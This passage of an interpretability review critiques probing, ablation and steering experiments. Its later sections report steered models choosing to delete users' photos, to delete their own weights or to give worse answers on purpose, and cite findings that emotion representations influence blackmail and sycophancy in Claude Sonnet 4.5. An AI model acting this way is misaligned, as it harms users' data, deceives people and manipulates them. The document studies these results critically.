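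A second control tests whether the procedure removed more than the intended property. Elazar and colleagues added the correct label back to the altered activations as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached 73.8%. This control can't detect a confound that matches the label on every item, because restoring the label also restores the confound.

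### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Many studies ablate only the single direction that their probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether this removes the information, using three tasks in which a model reads a sequence and gives an answer at every step:

- Parity: is the number of 1s so far odd or even?
- Permutations: what is the combined effect of all the reorderings of three objects so far?
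- Brackets: how deeply nested is the current position?

Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five kinds: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. Training each kind four times on each task gave 60 runs in total.

After ablating the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer on brackets and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on parity.

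For example, suppose a network stores the answer y twice in a two-number activation, (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves (0, y), so the activation still contains y and a new probe can read it. The model fails if its later layers use the first copy, but its output doesn't change if they use the second.

Jiang concludes that ablating one direction can't show whether a model needs the information, however much accuracy drops. A large drop that control directions don't produce still shows that the model relies on that particular direction, but a drop near zero shows much less. On parity and permutations, ablating one direction reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%, which could have suggested that they didn't use the information at all.

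Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, stopping when the probe was at chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. The damage is a relative drop:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Relative drop | Relative drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 (0.500) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
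| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (0.500) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 (0.167) | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |

Erasing this larger subspace reverses the earlier result. On parity and permutations, nine of the ten combinations lost 78–98% of their accuracy above chance, compared with at most 4% when random subspaces were erased. But the erasure was often incomplete. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least one run reached the 100-direction limit before the probe fell to chance.

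The parity and permutation results are also weaker evidence about internal processing than they appear to be. Jiang erased almost all of these subspaces after the last of the four layers, and the erased variable was the answer the model had to give. If the output layer is linear, as it usually is, removing everything a linear probe can read must also ruin the output. Surprisingly, one Mamba run still solved parity although the new probe was at chance. The final normalization step may have made a nonlinear trace of the answer readable to the output layer, or the probe may have missed something.

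The bracket results are more informative because Jiang erased the subspace earlier in the network, with at least one layer after it. Removing 100 directions isn't a fair test on this task because removing 100 random ones also does great damage. When Jiang removed 32 directions, the transformer lost 83% of its above-chance accuracy and the two Mamba networks lost 56% and 67%, while removing 32 random directions reduced it by less than 4%.

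In Pythia-160M, a pretrained model adapted to the bracket task, Jiang found that probe accuracy was highest at layer 11 (98.8%), but ablating the probe's direction caused the largest drop in performance (30 points) at layer 7. A study that intervenes only at the best probing layer can therefore miss an effect.

### Probes that predict but fail under intervention

The way researchers fit a probe can also decide whether an intervention works. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. In principal-component coordinates, the entries of the activation are uncorrelated, and the weight on each component is:

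weight = covariance of component and target / (variance of component + λ/n)

Here n is the number of texts and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero for least squares. In a finite sample, a component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it, typically σ_component σ_target / √n. Dividing this covariance by a very small variance gives a large weight.

Suppose there are 8,000 texts and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One component also has a standard deviation of 1 and correlates with the target at 0.5. Another has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real relation to the target. Least squares gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a typical weight of 1.1, so the probe's direction points mostly along the unrelated component. This barely affects the probe's predictions, because the second component varies so little that it adds only about 0.01 to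 a typical prediction. Ridge regression with λ = 10,000 gives weights of 0.22 and about 0.0001.

Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B, using prompts that say a named person "was born in 19", so that the next digit gives the decade. They took pairs of people and interchanged the component along the probe's direction. If the first person was born in the 1920s and the source person in the 1980s, the model's expected digit should move from 2 towards 8. The intervention loss measures how far it misses:

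intervention loss = average of ‖output after intervention − g(f + δf)‖²

Here f is the original value, δf is the intended change, and g gives the correct output for any value. An output that stays at 2 contributes 36 to the average, and one that moves to 5 contributes 9. For comparison, the researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that trained a third direction to minimize the intervention loss itself.

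| Direction for birth year | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to third direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The least-squares direction predicts birth year best, but intervening along it gives the same loss as not intervening. Intervening along the ridge direction roughly halves the loss. As the ridge penalty λ increases, prediction error only rises, while intervention loss falls to a minimum and then rises again. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by its effect under intervention.

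The prediction errors in the table come from the same data the researchers used to fit the probes. On held-out names, the least-squares error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge error was 0.28, so a test set would have revealed the problem in Llama. A test set would not have revealed it in their second experiment, on a small transformer that predicts symbols from a simple random process. There, the least-squares probe also predicted better on held-out data, but intervening along its direction had almost no effect.

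The interchange moves an activation only as far as two people naturally differ along the direction. The standard deviation along the least-squares direction is about 0.14, compared with 2.0 for ridge, so the least-squares intervention is much smaller. Its failure shows that the model doesn't get birth year from the natural variation along this direction. A larger push might still change the output, but that wouldn't be evidence about how the model normally works.

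Emneby and colleagues tested only one large language model. Their theory covers probes that predict numbers, but most probes are classifiers. The theory explains why least squares goes wrong, but not why ridge regression should find the direction that a model uses.

### Random directions as a control

Sahoo and colleagues, whose probe identified reasoning types perfectly, also used steering to test whether Qwen3-14B uses the direction between two types. They took at most 15 questions that the model had answered incorrectly and added the difference between the two types' average activations at layer 32. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for twenty random directions added at the same strength.

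Every answer was wrong to begin with, so the score could only go up, and any disturbance that changes some answers is likely to correct a few. Without the random directions for comparison, 40% would look like a large effect.

To compare the chosen direction with the random ones, Sahoo and colleagues calculated:

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

The p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), where N is the number of random directions and k is how many of them do at least as well as the chosen one. With k = 5 and N = 20, p is 6/21, or 0.286. The paper concludes that the separation between the types has no functional link to reasoning.

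The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Its smallest possible p-value is 1/21, about 0.048, so the result is significant at the 5% level only if the chosen direction beats all 20 random ones. With 15 independent questions, a direction that truly corrected 60% of such answers, nearly twice the random average, would beat all 20 only about 56% of the time. If the true rate were 40%, it would do so about 10% of the time. Correcting wrong answers is also an indirect measure of whether the type of reasoning changed.

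In another steering test, adding two directions for different reasoning types at once always made the output collapse, but so did adding pairs of random directions. The disturbance was strong enough to break the model every time, so the test can't show whether the choice of direction matters.

Even a well-powered comparison with random directions would be an easy test to pass. The average squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is 1 divided by the number of dimensions, so in Qwen3-14B's 5,120 dimensions the typical cosine is 1/√5120, or about 0.014. A random vector of length 10 moves the activation by only about 0.14 along any direction that the model uses. But a difference between two averages lies along directions in which real texts differ, and later layers probably respond to many of these. Beating random directions shows that the effect doesn't come from the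 size of the added vector alone, but a direction for "long passage" or "science question" might beat them just as easily.

Researchers can improve random-direction controls by matching them on variance, as Barenholtz did for place names. In Jiang's single-direction ablations, ablating such controls never reduced above-chance accuracy by more than 0.4%. But these random directions still don't correspond to any concept. Researchers can also build a control direction from the same texts with shuffled labels, as Noël did for evaluation awareness. To test whether an effect is specific to one concept, they need directions for related concepts, scaled to the same length.

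### Steering with a pain direction

Tagliabue and colleagues tested their pain direction against random directions and directions for related emotions. They first steered all 25 models while the models continued neutral sentences that ended with "I feel:", such as one about putting something in a drawer. As the steering strength increased, the continuations went from feeling lost or lonely to feeling worthless, and then to repetition or nonsense.

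This result is only weak evidence against the vocabulary objection, that the direction encodes words associated with pain and not pain itself, because the prompts call for a feeling and applying the model's output layer directly to the pain direction favours words such as "hurt", "shame" and "worthless". The direction from the templated sentences favours physical words such as "burning" and "excruciating", but steering with it also produced statements of worthlessness in 23 of the 25 models, with almost no bodily language. Later layers therefore do more than pass on the direction's own vocabulary, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the objection. The test still measures only what the models write.

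In a second experiment, Qwen2.5 models had to press one of two buttons. The researchers had first fine-tuned the models to stop denying that they have internal states. The buttons had names such as "violet" and "yellow", and each came with a description of what it did. The table shows how often, in percent, the 32-billion-parameter model chose the first option in each row. All steering vectors had the same length.

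| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 15 | 36 | 88 |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0 | 19 | 16 | 61 | 94 |
| Give a worse next answer, or do nothing | 0 | 4 | 11 | 14 | 21 |
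| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sadness direction is the most useful control here. When the alternative was to do nothing, it produced most of the effect that the pain direction did, so that result is not specific to pain. In the 72-billion-parameter model, sadness led to slightly more deletions than pain in that condition (54% against 51%). When the alternative was to turn on a lamp, the pain direction had a much larger effect than any of the others.

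The 32-billion-parameter model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly with pain steering and 137 without, so general confusion doesn't explain its choices. But the effect depends on the steering strength. At half the strength, most choices were close to those of the unsteered model. At one and a half times the strength, the model deleted the photos 40% of the time when the delete button came first and 71% when it came second.

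### How many random directions are enough

Another set of buttons combined harm with a promise, such as relieving the model's pain but deleting the user's files. In the two larger models, pain steering led to more harmful choices than ten random directions pooled, with p-values from 0.019 down to 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Tagliabue and colleagues later tried 100 random directions on the 32-billion-parameter model, and 22 of them led to at least as many harmful choices across these buttons as the pain direction did. The formula that Sahoo and colleagues used gives a p-value of 23/101, or about 0.23.

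The tiny p-values came from comparing many conversations, but they don't account for how much random directions differ from one another. With only ten random directions, adding more conversations makes the estimate for those ten more precise but provides little information about other directions. The evidence is much better for the buttons that promised no relief. On the three photo choices and the lamp choice for the model's own weights, at most five of the 100 random directions matched the pain direction on any one choice.

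Steering with random directions also undercut an apparent sign that the model was seeking relief from pain. The 32-billion-parameter model was much less likely to press a button again if the first press had turned the pain steering off than if the button had secretly done nothing. The gap was 58 percentage points with pain steering and 52 with random directions, so the model's choices depended on whether steering was on, not on relief from pain in particular.

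### Does steering answer the vocabulary objection?

A model that answers "violet" because that button deletes the photos has to connect the button's name with its description. Raising the probability of pain-related words can't by itself make the model do this, so the direction affects more than the choice of emotional words.

When Tagliabue and colleagues asked the steered model which button was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts. It never named the harmful button as better and the harmless one as worse. The steering direction may simply draw the model's answer towards whichever description involves loss or destruction. The researchers accept that the model's choices of the harmful button don't show a preference for harm. Those choices also don't show that the model acts out of pain.

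Steering also shows only what a direction can do at an artificial strength, which may differ from what it does in normal use. Activity along the pain direction rises when a user insults or manipulates the model. But in 140 such conversations without steering, the model made 560 choices and never chose to delete the photos. Deleting photos is extreme, so a milder option might have revealed a smaller effect.

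Removing the pain direction didn't change how 24 of the 25 models responded to hostile users either. The models may still use the direction, since their normal replies contained no distress that removal could reduce. Jiang's results suggest that information about pain could also remain in other directions, although the researchers did try removing several directions at once.

The evidence for emotions raises the same issue. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their emotion representations influence how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 engages in blackmail and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These outcomes are behaviours rather than emotion words, but a direction built from stories about desperate people could also carry associations with threats and extreme measures. Barenholtz also mentions other researchers' proposal that emotion directions act through vocabulary.

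A more direct test would steer the model with a direction built from vocabulary alone. Researchers could average the model's activations for isolated pain words, subtract the average for equally common neutral words, and scale the result to the length of the original direction. If this direction led to the same button choices, the associations of pain words would be enough to explain the original result. If it changed only the model's emotional language, the sentences used to build the original direction must have contributed something beyond those associations.
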